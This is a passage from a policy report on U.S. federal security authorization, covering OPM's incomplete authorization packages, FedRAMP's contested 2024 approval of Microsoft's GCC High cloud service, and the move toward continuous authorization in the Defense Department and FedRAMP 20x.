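The other packages had similar gaps. The auditors never received current, valid copies of 51 of the 336 documents they expected across the 28 packages. Many packages lacked evidence of a thorough security test, which is what an authorizing official most needs. The auditors were most concerned that the assessors themselves did not have enough accurate and complete information to judge the risks, and concluded that the officials who signed could not have made "a reasonably informed risk-based decision".

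OPM did not claim that the packages were complete. It said it had wanted to reach an initial level of compliance, and that the network's boundary was changing while the assessor was testing it. The agency authorized the main network for one year instead of three because of the known problems, and it had already begun a second review when the auditors reported. Shortening the term was a sensible use of the official's powers. The auditors also credited OPM with better guidance and a notably improved program. The test was hurried, but it was more useful than no test because it exposed 202 deficient controls.

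But the sprint was a response to a count of missing authorizations, and an agency can reduce that count by signing documents without understanding its systems any better. OPM signed authorizations before it had all the evidence to support them. The auditors still classed its handling of authorizations as a material weakness, the same grade they had given it when 11 systems had no valid authorization. They recommended that OPM test its main network properly and identify what was missing from the other authorization packages. They did not recommend withdrawing any of the new authorizations in the meantime.

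### Which officials left

At the June 2015 hearing, Archuleta testified that nobody had lost a job over the breaches. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called on officials to resign. He cited the unencrypted Social Security numbers and the agency's failure to carry out a risk assessment, but not the expired authorizations.

Archuleta resigned in July 2015 under pressure over the breaches. Beth Cobert was acting director by November, when the inspector general wrote *Audit of the Office of Personnel Management's Fiscal Year 2015 Consolidated Financial Statements* (McFarland, 2015). Seymour retired in February 2016. The audits of 2014, 2015 and 2017 do not mention a penalty for any official who let an authorization lapse or signed an incomplete package.

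## Microsoft's GCC High, 2020 to 2024: a cloud service approved because it was already in use

The officials at the Office of Personnel Management who kept unauthorized systems running needed those systems for their own work. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is further removed from the systems it authorizes, because it reviews commercial cloud services on behalf of other agencies. But in December 2024 it authorized Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) largely because agencies were already using it, even though FedRAMP's own reviewers had reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

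GCC High is a set of Office 365 services, including email and Teams, for government data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm. Most of the public evidence comes from an investigation that ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published in March 2026. The reporters used internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors. Several of the interviewees spoke anonymously, so their accounts of private conversations are weaker evidence than the documents.

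### How FedRAMP divides the work

The White House created FedRAMP in 2011, when it was urging agencies to move from their own servers to commercial data centers. Until then, agencies had vetted cloud services separately and sometimes interpreted the same security rules differently. FedRAMP was supposed to let the government vet each service once and reuse the result. It is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing.

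GCC High took what FedRAMP calls the agency path. Microsoft hired a FedRAMP-accredited assessor, which tested the safeguards and wrote a report. The Justice Department, as the sponsoring agency, then did its own evaluation and signed an authorization for its own use. Finally, FedRAMP's reviewers had to decide whether other agencies could rely on the authorization package, although each of those agencies would still need its own official to sign an authorization.

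Two officials therefore accept risk for different purposes. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), a White House memorandum, lets each agency's authorizing official decide how much risk that agency can tolerate, while the FedRAMP director decides how much is acceptable in a service that carries the FedRAMP label.

The label has legal force because a 2022 law requires agencies to presume that the assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for systems at the same impact level or below. An agency can depart from that presumption if it has a demonstrable need for more security, or if it finds the package "wholly or substantially deficient". Once FedRAMP approves a service, the company no longer has to persuade each agency that the service is safe, and an agency with doubts has to justify them.

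FedRAMP's small staff couldn't keep up with demand, so many agencies reviewed products themselves and began using them before FedRAMP had finished, or even started, its own review. FedRAMP's online marketplace listed these products as "in process", which amounted to free advertising for the companies.

### The missing diagrams

Some Justice Department officials were nervous about putting court and law enforcement records in the cloud. The department allowed only U.S. citizens to help run or maintain its computer systems unless it granted a waiver. Its technical staff believed GCC High could meet that rule. Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, authorized the product in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. Microsoft dates the first agency authorization to April 2020, the month the package reached FedRAMP.

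Around the same time, the Government Accountability Office found that some agencies' reviews were poor and that FedRAMP had approved many packages with details missing. FedRAMP's reviewers began to examine packages more closely. For GCC High, they asked for data flow diagrams, which show how data moves from server to server and where software encrypts and decrypts it. FedRAMP requires encryption in transit so that anyone who intercepts the data cannot read it. A general statement that a service uses encryption isn't enough, because the data may still be exposed on part of its route.

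Microsoft said that drawing diagrams for every service would be too challenging, so the reviewers offered to begin with Exchange Online, the email service. It is one of 18 Office 365 components that Richard Wakeman, a Microsoft security architect, later listed in *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)* (2024). Months later the company sent a white paper on its encryption strategy, but the paper did not show where data was encrypted and decrypted. The reviewers supplied a template. Microsoft's diagrams still did not meet it, and the reviewers never moved on to the other services.

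John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the reviewers, told ProPublica that there was "no standard to draw them to", so something was always missing. Microsoft says it found other ways to supply the information. Bergin's complaint is partly fair, because if reviewers decide case by case how much detail is enough, an applicant can't tell when it has finished. But the template gave Microsoft a model to follow, and members of the FedRAMP team said Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

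Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers offered another explanation, that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled for years to map its products. People familiar with the technology blamed decades-old code. If these accounts are right, the missing diagrams mattered for security, because a company that cannot trace its data will have trouble confirming that it is encrypted everywhere. Microsoft acknowledges the complexity but maintains that its cloud products meet federal requirements.

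### FedRAMP ends the review, then restarts it

In the summer of 2023, the White House called Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, about the theft of emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials. Chinese state hackers had broken into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service than GCC High. FedRAMP had approved GCC for moderately sensitive data, according to ProPublica. Conrad concluded from the call that the White House would support him in holding Microsoft to the same standards as other companies, and that FedRAMP would take the blame if hackers breached a service it had approved.

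That October, Conrad told Microsoft that FedRAMP was ending its work on GCC High. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with the company, but still did not have the diagrams. If Microsoft wanted an authorization, it would have to start again. One reviewer told the Justice Department that the team could not "even quantify the unknowns". The reviewer added that the team had found a problem in every part of the system it had managed to see inside, which was a good reason to expect more in the parts it had not seen.

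Conrad's email did not make any agency stop using the product. According to a Justice Department official, Bergin then urged the department to "throw around our weight" to get the authorization through. When the parties met at GSA headquarters in December 2023, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sat beside him and criticized FedRAMP's work, according to two people who were there.

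Microsoft kept marketing GCC High. In the post that listed the components, published in April 2024 and revised that July, Wakeman wrote that the company was "in the process of finishing" FedRAMP's review, although Conrad had told it months earlier to start over. The post also advertised FedRAMP "equivalency" to defense contractors, who must use cloud services that meet FedRAMP standards. Wakeman described equivalency as requiring every step toward authorization except FedRAMP's own review, which Microsoft had failed to complete. Some contractors worried that they were out of compliance, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

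Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's permanent director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review within about a month. A new team set aside the dispute over diagrams and tried to examine other evidence. It finished reviewing only Exchange Online and Teams, but found problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. According to the team's summary, these problems and the poor documentation "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions".

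### The decision to authorize

According to the same summary, the team judged it "better value" to approve GCC High on condition that government oversight continued, because refusing authorization would affect the agencies that used the product. FedRAMP authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024. In an attached cover report, it described the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and told agencies to read the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft.

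The approval has a reasonable defense. Cutting off a department's email would seriously damage its mission, and officials have to weigh that along with security. The Justice Department also considered the cloud an improvement on the old government-run data centers. If FedRAMP had refused, agencies might have kept using GCC High without the conditions that came with approval.

That defense works better for the Justice Department than for FedRAMP. FedRAMP was also deciding for agencies that had never used GCC High and would have suffered no disruption from a refusal. Once FedRAMP approved the service, those agencies had to presume that the assessment was adequate, even though FedRAMP warned them in its cover report that much remained unknown. FedRAMP could have tried to let existing customers continue for a fixed period and withhold approval for everyone else until Microsoft answered the questions.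 ProPublica's account gives no sign that anyone considered this.

Microsoft rejects the criticism. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the executive in charge of Office 365 engineering, called the reporting "flawed" and said GCC High had passed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". Lorimer was counting the work of the Justice Department and the assessors as well as FedRAMP's, but "exhaustive" is hard to accept when FedRAMP's last team of reviewers finished reviewing only two services. Lorimer also wrote that the authorization included a plan of action and milestones for the remaining items. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had met FedRAMP's conditions and had never received the team's critical feedback. Bergin called the findings "pretty damning" when reporters read them to him.

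In 2025, Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers in China to service its government cloud systems, including GCC High. Microsoft acknowledged that the security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told department officials about them before 2020. Even if it did, an official who relied on the written package would not have known about this risk. Microsoft has since ended the practice in government systems. *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (Dudley, 2025) reports that the Pentagon, whose systems the engineers also serviced, sent the company a letter of concern and opened an investigation.

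These accounts do not show that the engineers compromised any data or that hackers breached GCC High. The diagrams would not have revealed the arrangement either, because they trace data rather than staff.

### Why use during the review decided the outcome

FedRAMP allowed agencies to deploy GCC High while it was still reviewing it. In April 2020, refusing to authorize GCC High would mainly have affected Microsoft and the Justice Department. By 2024, Microsoft could name the Department of Homeland Security and the Treasury as customers with their own authorizations, and was selling GCC High to defense companies such as Boeing. Each new customer made a refusal more disruptive for the government.

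The delay hurt Microsoft much less. The company wanted the label, and Bergin complained that the product could not go to market "full sail" without it. But Microsoft could win customers while the reviewers waited, so it had little commercial reason to answer difficult questions quickly. The published evidence does not show that Microsoft stalled on purpose, but these incentives would have favored a slow applicant even if its engineers were doing their best.

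FedRAMP made its position worse by letting the review run for more than three years before it tried to end it. An early refusal would have disrupted far fewer people. FedRAMP could also have looked for a way to limit use of the service while questions remained open, as the Army does with its interim authorizations to test.

Agencies still choose products before FedRAMP has approved them. The Department of Veterans Affairs has clarified that cloud companies do not need an existing FedRAMP certification to win its contracts (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). This opens the competition to newer companies. A winning company still needs permission to operate, but the department may have money and plans tied to its product before anyone finishes the security review. Christopher Marcum, a former White House policy official, argued more broadly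 in FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026) that a recent Microsoft outage had exposed the danger of depending on one supplier.

### Assessors chosen and paid by Microsoft

The company under assessment chooses and pays its assessor, though FedRAMP calls assessors independent. GSA says this creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet their ethical and contractual obligations. But FedRAMP evidently saw some danger, because it encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence about problems they would not raise with a client or put in a report.

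A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms did this in 2020: Coalfire, Microsoft's first assessor for GCC High, and Kratos, which replaced it. The reviewer said both admitted that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment.

Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. It says Microsoft submitted every diagram FedRAMP required, and that its own discussions with FedRAMP were ordinary cooperation. Coalfire declined to answer questions, and Microsoft says it knew of no private channel. The specific allegation depends on one anonymous person, but Kratos has a commercial reason to deny it. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to loss of accreditation, because it thought the firm should press Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more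 training. The plan is good evidence that FedRAMP distrusted the firm's work, but it does not prove that Kratos privately shared the reviewers' doubts.

If the former reviewer is right, FedRAMP learned something that agencies reading the package did not. Those agencies would have read a formal assessment in which Kratos recommended GCC High. GSA says an assessor with a concern should record it as a formal finding so that the company can fix it, but an assessor who does that may lose the client. ProPublica had earlier reported that Microsoft hired Kratos both to guide it through the initial authorizations and to carry out the annual assessments that followed. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) cites the payment arrangement as a warning for agencies now adopting AI.

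FedRAMP took its doubts to Kratos, the assessor. Bergin argued that it should have taken them there and not to Microsoft, since FedRAMP approves the assessors. But if FedRAMP had to accept whatever an accredited assessor concluded, the only remaining check would be the sponsoring agency, which in this case wanted the product approved.

### The official who had already signed

Rogers had a personal stake in FedRAMP's decision. She had signed the Justice Department's authorization of GCC High in 2020, accepting its risk, and had won praise for modernizing the department's technology. FedRAMP's approval would have helped protect her from blame if hackers broke in. The department also could not easily replace a product it had deployed so widely.

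Former employees of GSA and FedRAMP said Rogers repeatedly urged the program to "get this thing over the line". Eric Mill, then GSA's executive director for cloud strategy, said FedRAMP's staff and contractors thought she was unwilling to pressure Microsoft. Personal accountability is supposed to make officials careful before they sign. After they sign, it also gives them a reason to defend the decision, because a later finding against the product would reflect badly on them.

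Rogers may simply have believed that her department had done the work properly. In Microsoft's statement, she says that FedRAMP's approach was misguided and that it "improperly dismissed" the department's extensive evaluations.

Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. The company says there is "absolutely no connection" between her job and the GCC High decisions, and that she and the company followed all ethics rules. No published evidence contradicts this. She already had reasons to want the product approved, and they are enough to explain her conduct without the prospect of a job.

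Microsoft also hired Lisa Monaco, who was deputy attorney general until January 2025. In 2021 she started a Justice Department initiative to pursue contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. Microsoft says she does not work on federal contracts, and no published account shows that she had a part in authorizing GCC High.

In the Washington Examiner's *Biden officials who backed Microsoft software breached by China* (2026), Geoffrey Cain of the Tech Integrity Project, an advocacy group, called it a "structural conflict of interest" that the department was promoting the product while being responsible for prosecuting companies that misstate their security. The article confuses GCC High with GCC, the service that the Chinese hackers breached, but Cain's point does not depend on that mistake.

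### A prosecution for false statements

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former product manager at Accenture's federal contracting business over a FedRAMP package. ClearanceJobs (2025) lists the charges as major government fraud, two counts of wire fraud and two counts of obstructing federal audits. Foley's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud*, a law firm's analysis, describes the case as an escalation from civil suits to criminal charges against an individual.

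Prosecutors allege that the manager hid security gaps from assessors in 2020 and 2021 and told colleagues to disguise the system's condition during tests and demonstrations. An outside firm warned in June 2020 that more than 100 controls were not yet in place, according to Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform's security* (2025). The manager allegedly approved the submission to government auditors a month later. Prosecutors also accuse her of giving the Army false information to get it to sponsor the product for a military authorization. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which does not face charges, says it brought the matter to the government.

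The Accenture indictment alleges lies about which safeguards existed. FedRAMP's main complaint about Microsoft was that it did not supply enough information, and the reviewers knew that when they approved GCC High. An applicant that leaves a question visibly unanswered is in less legal danger than one that answers it falsely, so the remedy for missing evidence has to come from whoever can refuse approval. ProPublica found no public sign of a similar case against Microsoft or anyone else involved in authorizing GCC High.

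### What FedRAMP now considers its job

In July 2024, five months before the authorization, Young's OMB memorandum said FedRAMP had to be expert enough to check cloud providers' security claims for itself, and specifically required it to validate their encryption schemes. GSA has since described a smaller role, telling ProPublica that FedRAMP's job is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. The unchanged memorandum is still on FedRAMP's website.

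The smaller role makes some sense, since the risk of a service depends on how an agency uses it. But GCC High fell short of this standard too. FedRAMP's reviewers had written that the gaps in the evidence made informed decisions harder, and the program passed those gaps on to agencies with a warning.

Many agencies are poorly placed to fill such gaps because they often lack the staff for a thorough review, and some struggle to monitor the services they already use. The Government Accountability Office told the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement cloud monitoring and incident response (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*). A version of FedRAMP's rules previewed in May also bars agencies from adding security requirements to a certified service unless the agency head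 or a delegate finds a demonstrable need, though agencies may still ask questions about the evidence (FedRAMP, 2026).

FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its smallest in a decade, after cuts by the Trump administration. It is approving services at a record pace while it replaces its old process with one called FedRAMP 20x. Former staff told ProPublica that the program has become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA says reforms since 2020 have strengthened oversight.

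Microsoft published its reply on the day the investigation appeared. Congress, GSA and the Justice Department do not appear to have announced any inquiry into the GCC High authorization since then. GSA put Waterman on leave around the beginning of August 2026 for an unrelated reason, comments about the hiring preference for veterans, and had reinstated the director by August 26, according to *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* (Will, 2026). FedRAMP does threaten to withdraw approvals. In July, FedRAMP (2026) listed several services as "pending revocation" because their providers had not answered a test email, and gave the companies until August 4 to submit a plan to fix the problem.

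## Ongoing authorization in the military and in federal cloud services

At the Office of Personnel Management, a three-year end date did not prompt anyone to review a system again. Ongoing authorization replaces the end date with a repeated decision, in which an official accepts the risk again every few weeks using evidence that staff and software collect while the system runs. White House policy has allowed this in place of the three-year renewal since November 2013, and the Air Force approved its first version in 2018. Ongoing authorization works only if someone watches the system. In *Outpaced*, a study of military authorization published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) found that this rarely happens.

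### How ongoing authorization works

*Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) sets out NIST's method. A system can move to ongoing authorization under two conditions. First, an official must already have authorized it after a review of all its controls, so an agency can't use monitoring to skip the first full assessment. Second, the agency must have a program that monitors every control at suitable intervals. The official then signs a new decision document, which removes the system's old termination date and commits the official to regular reviews.

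Monitoring covers the system's own controls and those it inherits from shared services. Software checks as many controls as possible, and people check the rest. For systems with a moderate or high impact level, someone independent of the project must produce or analyze the evidence. The results go into a reporting tool, where the official finds an up-to-date authorization package. NIST calls this monitoring "continuous," by which it means often enough to support a decision, and notes that any data collection happens at intervals.

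Each agency decides how often the official reviews a system. NIST's example is weekly for high-impact systems, every two weeks for moderate ones and monthly for low ones. On that schedule, the official responsible for the heating-benefits website described earlier would review it 26 times a year. Each time, the official either affirms that the risk is still acceptable or declines to and asks for changes.

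Ongoing authorization calls for an immediate review, between the scheduled ones, when a measurement crosses a threshold the agency set in advance or when an event occurs that could reopen an ordinary authorization, such as a significant change to the system. If the risk is still tolerable, ongoing authorization continues. Otherwise, the official or the agency's risk executive can order a full reauthorization, which may cover every control or only those the event affects. NIST gives a catastrophic breach and a failure of the monitoring program as examples of when this might happen.

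A weakness of ongoing authorization is that an approval can continue when nobody reviews it. NIST's guidance sets no automatic stop for a missed review, so an approval without an end date stands until the official withholds agreement. If it had an end date, it would lapse when ignored, and auditors could count the lapse, as they did at OPM. The guidance also lets the agency decide how formal each acknowledgment must be, so a busy official could affirm dozens of systems without reading much. As a safeguard, NIST lets an agency drop end dates only if its monitoring is strong enough, but the agency judges that itself.

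### Continuous authorization in the Defense Department

Military software teams wanted ongoing authorization mainly for speed. A team that releases updates every week cannot wait months for an official to decide whether each one is a significant change. According to Rise8's *cATO Playbook* (2023), Air Force official Lauren Knausenberger approved the first "Continuous Authority to Operate" on April 18, 2018, for a software unit called Kessel Run. The approval covered the unit's method of building, testing and releasing software, so any update that passed the unit's checks could go live without a separate decision.

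The U.S. Transportation Command is also moving this way, according to interviews reported in *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025). Once officials there approve the release process, they no longer need to approve each release. They are then accepting the risk of software that nobody has written yet, based on the checks it will have to pass.

The term "continuous authority to operate" spread faster than the security checks did. Rise8's *History* criticizes many organizations for releasing software continuously without doing the security work, which it calls "Shadow ATO". Bryon Kroger, who coined the original term, founded Rise8 and has an interest in a strict definition. But Jason Weiss, then the Defense Department's chief software officer, also said that the services had used the term in different ways and caused confusion, Federal News Network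 reported.

The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) was meant to settle the definition. The memo concedes that the department had concentrated on obtaining authorizations and fallen short on monitoring afterward. It sets three requirements for a continuous authorization:

- a dashboard that receives data on every security control, in near real time where possible
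- the ability to respond to an attack as it happens, for which scanning and patching alone do not qualify
- an approved design for building software, so that nobody can easily slip bad code into the supply chain

The authorizing official can't grant this status alone. The official and the security chief of the military service or agency concerned take the evidence to the department's chief information security officer, who decides. An approval has no expiration date and lasts as long as the system maintains the required level of security.

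The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*, which Carroll dates to 2024, then set out more detailed rules. DevSecOps means building security checks into the everyday work of writing and releasing software. An applicant must already have an ordinary authorization, with no open finding rated "High" or "Very High". Assessors examine the software platform, the procedures for using it and staff training. Automated checks may run every hour, minute or second, while staff might repeat the manual ones once a year. A qualified outside party must try to break in within 90 days and then annually.

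The criteria also explain how the department can withdraw the status. The team sets thresholds in advance, and software raises an alert when something goes wrong. If the problem falls outside the thresholds, the assessor or the specialists who defend the system may open a review, and the chief information security officer decides whether to revoke the status. Crossing a threshold does not stop anything automatically. The 2022 memo lists poor security, a lower tolerance for risk, and an incident caused by careless practice as possible grounds for revocation.

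A system that loses its continuous authorization can return to its ordinary authorization if the official who signed it agrees. The system keeps running, but the team can no longer release updates without separate approval. Like a bad performance review at OPM, this penalty is small enough for officials to impose. If the version already running were dangerous, the official would instead have to use the ordinary power to halt the system.

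On October 24, 2024, David McKeown, who had signed the memo 32 months earlier, said that the department had not yet awarded any continuous authorizations under it and had "three really good candidates", according to MeriTalk's Lisbeth Perez. This suggests that the department was not granting the new status freely. It also means that most military systems still depended on the older approvals.

### Replacing documents with data

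In September 2025 the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its version of NIST's framework. Earlier that year Katie Arrington, then its acting chief information officer, had said she was "blowing up the ATOs". The department said the old framework's static checklists and manual work slowed delivery and left systems open to attack.

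In the construct's five phases, engineers design security into a system, build it, test it under stress, deploy it with automated monitoring, and run it using live dashboards and alerts. The announcement lists ten principles, including automation, reuse of assessments, and attention to the "critical controls" that matter most. It gives no thresholds for withdrawing an authorization and no deadlines for officials. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, has since said the overhaul is under way, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. Carroll judged in August 2026 that it was too early to assess the results. She expects the construct to help cloud applications that fit existing military platforms more than unfamiliar commercial products.

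Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said in Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026) that the Army had concentrated network-level authorization in about seven people while giving commanders more authority over their own systems. On October 23, 2026, the Army opened Project Gatekeeper to speed up the accreditation of software from outside vendors. It plans to add frontier AI models to the project's security testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*).

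FedRAMP 20x is the equivalent effort for commercial cloud services that hold unclassified data. Companies submit security documents that software can read, programs validate the evidence automatically, and AI helps with the assessment. FedRAMP has a strong practical reason to try this, since it considers its ability to hire and keep staff its greatest risk.

Some services passed the new process in 2026. Vanta, which sells software for managing compliance, earned a "Class C" certification in July (Edwards, 2026, *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*). Such a company is about as well prepared for automated review as any applicant could be. Its success shows that applicants can pass, but not how a large, old product would fare or whether faster reviews catch as many faults as slower ones.

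The GCC High case suggests a limit to what automation can fix. Software could have flagged Microsoft's missing diagrams on the first day, but someone would still have had to refuse approval because of them.

### How long authorization takes

Carroll, a Space Force fellow at the center when she did the research, searched public sources and internal government repositories for figures on how long authorization takes. She found no baseline for the whole process or for any stage of it, so her study is qualitative. It draws on government documents, academic papers, congressional testimony, news reports, and the experience of authorizing officials, program managers and contractors. To show how the rules interact, she follows a hypothetical program manager who wants to give a commercial AI drone swarm to Air Force, Army and Navy units.

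That method is good for explaining how delays arise but cannot show how common each one is, as Carroll herself says. Her chart of where the time goes, which puts a disproportionate share before anyone installs a control, is an illustration based on practitioners' accounts.

Estimates of how long authorization takes vary widely. Porchia and Finkenstadt, who interviewed 17 Navy and Air Force personnel, give an expected time of 6 to 18 months, and sometimes 24. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which the longest took 36 months. More than half of those projects lost time waiting for passwords or access to a portal. The Air Force's fast-track reviews have taken as little as five weeks.

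Reported authorization times vary partly because people start counting at different points. A program manager counts from when the contract is awarded, an official from when a complete package arrives, and a contractor from the day someone explains the requirements. The shortest reported times also come from programs that already have an approved platform, which can supply more than 80 percent of the required controls. A company with a new product and no contacts waits much longer.

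The missing data weakens the cases both for and against reform. Without a baseline, the department can't show that a new process is faster or that the systems it reviewed for two years turned out safer than the ones it approved in five weeks.

### Too many systems for each official

Military authorizing officials are often generals or civilians of similar rank. According to Carroll, one official may be responsible for hundreds of systems, with only a handful of staff. An official who had 200 moderate-impact systems and followed NIST's two-week example would have to make about 100 risk decisions a week, and could examine the evidence for only a few.

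Officials in this position judge by what they can see quickly. Carroll writes that they come to treat a complete package in a familiar format as evidence of good security. Assessments range from an approval over the telephone to a physical audit. The assessors who know the paperwork seldom have experience breaking into systems. Carroll expects AI to widen this gap, because judging a model's training data and decision boundaries takes quite different skills from completing a package.

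Monitoring suffers most from the shortage of people. It became a formal requirement in 2014, yet Carroll says it "is rarely achieved" and that officials fall back on authorizations of one to three years. They review a system again when its authorization expires. In the meantime, a program manager with an urgent repair may have to guess whether it counts as a significant change. The manager can decide that it doesn't, release it and perhaps apologize later, or treat it as significant and risk leaving the known flaw in place for months until the official's staff find time to review the fix.

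Few people in the field defend the periodic review as a way to keep systems secure. Gary Buchanan, chief information officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, asked a conference, "Has anybody ever seen a stack of papers actually secure something?" GovCIO Media's *Agencies Push to Rethink ATOs as Continuous Risk Management* also quotes NIST's Victoria Yan Pillitteri, who said that agencies fixated on obtaining the authorization had missed its purpose. Both criticize how agencies carry out the process, and NIST had already recommended a better approach in its 2014 guidance.

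### Shopping for an official

The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, each responsible for a different area such as aircraft, finance or logistics. Outsiders have no central directory of who covers what. Carroll's drone swarm could plausibly go to the Air Force's official for aircraft, the Army's for base security, the Navy's for research, or the agency that runs the military's shared networks. The program manager asks around until someone agrees to take it.

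Practitioners call this "authorizing official shopping". Programs benefit from finding an official who they think will want less documentation or a gentler risk assessment. Carroll does not count how often programs shop for that reason, and some are only looking for an official who has time. At least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, faced a backlog of more than a year.

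Whatever the motive, the applicant gets some choice over who judges it, much as a cloud company chooses its own assessor under FedRAMP. A strict official loses applicants to a lenient one and may never learn about the systems that went elsewhere. NIST's rules are based on the assumption that the official has a real connection to the mission, which should leave the applicant few officials to choose from. There may be more to choose from when a system serves several missions.

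### Why officials repeat one another's work

Reciprocity, the reuse of another official's assessment, should spare a program from repeating all this for each service. Carroll found three obstacles. Officials want different controls and documents, even for similar systems. They often can't find or open each other's packages, and have to work out by hand which parts apply to the new setting. They also gain little from trusting a colleague's work, because they must still answer for the result. Many programs give up on reciprocity and build a second package from the first one's documents.

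A system that uses raw intelligence also needs approval from an official in the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon's reforms do not apply to those agencies, which have their own rules and answer to a different chief information officer.

Some of the repetition is worthwhile. The same software can be safe on a training base and dangerous in a combat zone, and the second official is supposed to check for this. FedRAMP has the opposite fault, since it puts the burden on any agency that doubts its assessment. A sensible rule would let the second official reuse test results freely but still require them to decide whether the new use is acceptable. NIST already has roughly this rule, but the officials Carroll describes can't easily get the results.

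### Why waiting is safer for the official

Carroll attributes the delays mostly to incentives. FISMA makes the authorizing official's superiors responsible for preventing breaches, but nobody holds the official accountable when a capability arrives late. The program, not the official, pays for extra safeguards. Refusing authorization or asking for another document is "legally defensible and institutionally safe".

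Officials also lose much of their influence once they sign. The official in Carroll's scenario insists on several hundred controls before launch, fearing that the program will do no further security work afterward. If officials could rely on monitoring systems and withdrawing authorization, they would have less reason to demand everything at the start.

The military separates its security officials from its program managers so that deadlines do not override security. The drawback is that the person who decides may bear almost none of the consequences when a useful system is delayed. At CMS, by contrast, Marilyn Tavenner was responsible for both the risk and the opening date when HealthCare.gov launched.

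The most serious account of harm from slow authorization comes from a former intelligence officer who believed that "software was the reason that a bunch of civilians had died". The officer said that repairs for known operational problems had been ready and waiting for authorization. Carroll takes the quotation from a podcast interview with Kroger, who is presumably the officer. Kroger founded Rise8, a firm that works on faster authorization. In the quotation, the officer names no system, date or operation, and an ellipsis separates the deaths from the delayed repairs. Carroll says only that civilians *may* have died because of the wait. The account cannot prove that authorization killed anyone, but it does show why delay isn't automatically the cautious choice, since an official who postpones a repair accepts the risk of the old version, usually without writing that down.

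The claim about blame also needs some qualification. Carroll names no authorizing official whom the military punished after a breach, and OPM's audits mention no penalty for anyone who signed a poor package. Fear of blame can shape behavior even if punishment is rare, especially when delay carries no risk.

Congress has started to discourage delay. Carroll reports that Section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires deadlines, a way to appeal and escalate stalled cases, and written reasons for delays. The department must also report to Congress twice a year on its decisions and refusals, which could begin to supply the missing data. She considers the section the only reform so far that directly changes the incentives, though she thinks its effect is uncertain. A deadline could push an official to sign before the evidence is ready, so Congress would need to look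 at both what officials approved and how quickly.

### The case for the authorizing official

People who have served as authorizing officials object to being called the bottleneck. Letteer and Sienkiewicz (2026), in *The ATO Bottleneck*, place much of the responsibility on vendors and government program managers. Ray Letteer was the Marine Corps' authorizing official, and Henry Sienkiewicz was chief information officer of the Defense Information Systems Agency. They say that signing affirms that someone understands the remaining risk and has weighed it against the mission.

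The official depends on other people for that understanding. If a vendor's documents are incomplete, or the system has changed since the assessors saw it, the official can delay, ask for the work to be redone, or approve "based on incomplete insight". On this view, a long wait may mean the official is doing the job. HealthCare.gov and GCC High support this view, since in both cases officials chose to approve without the full evidence. Letteer and Sienkiewicz want program managers to write measurable security standards into contracts, with consequences for vendors that miss them.

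Carroll would agree about the contracts but adds that vendors often can't find out what an official wants. A 2021 federal audit found that three of five weapons programs had signed contracts without specific cybersecurity requirements. Some officials keep their templates on portals that outsiders can't open.

Letteer and Sienkiewicz say that under the current process, agencies produce attractive packages instead of reducing risk, and that fear of a bad audit leads to still more paper. This criticism from a former official supports Carroll's account of incentives. They propose having software generate evidence as engineers work, so that the authorizing official can concentrate on what has changed. They estimate that automation would cut the time by 40 to 60 percent but cite no data.

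*Stewards of Mission Risk* (Stempfley, Letteer and Sienkiewicz, 2026) calls the authorizing official a "mission-risk executive". That term fits NIST's idof the role, but not an official who handles hundreds of systems and isn't responsible for whether any of them arrives on time.

### What to require before first use

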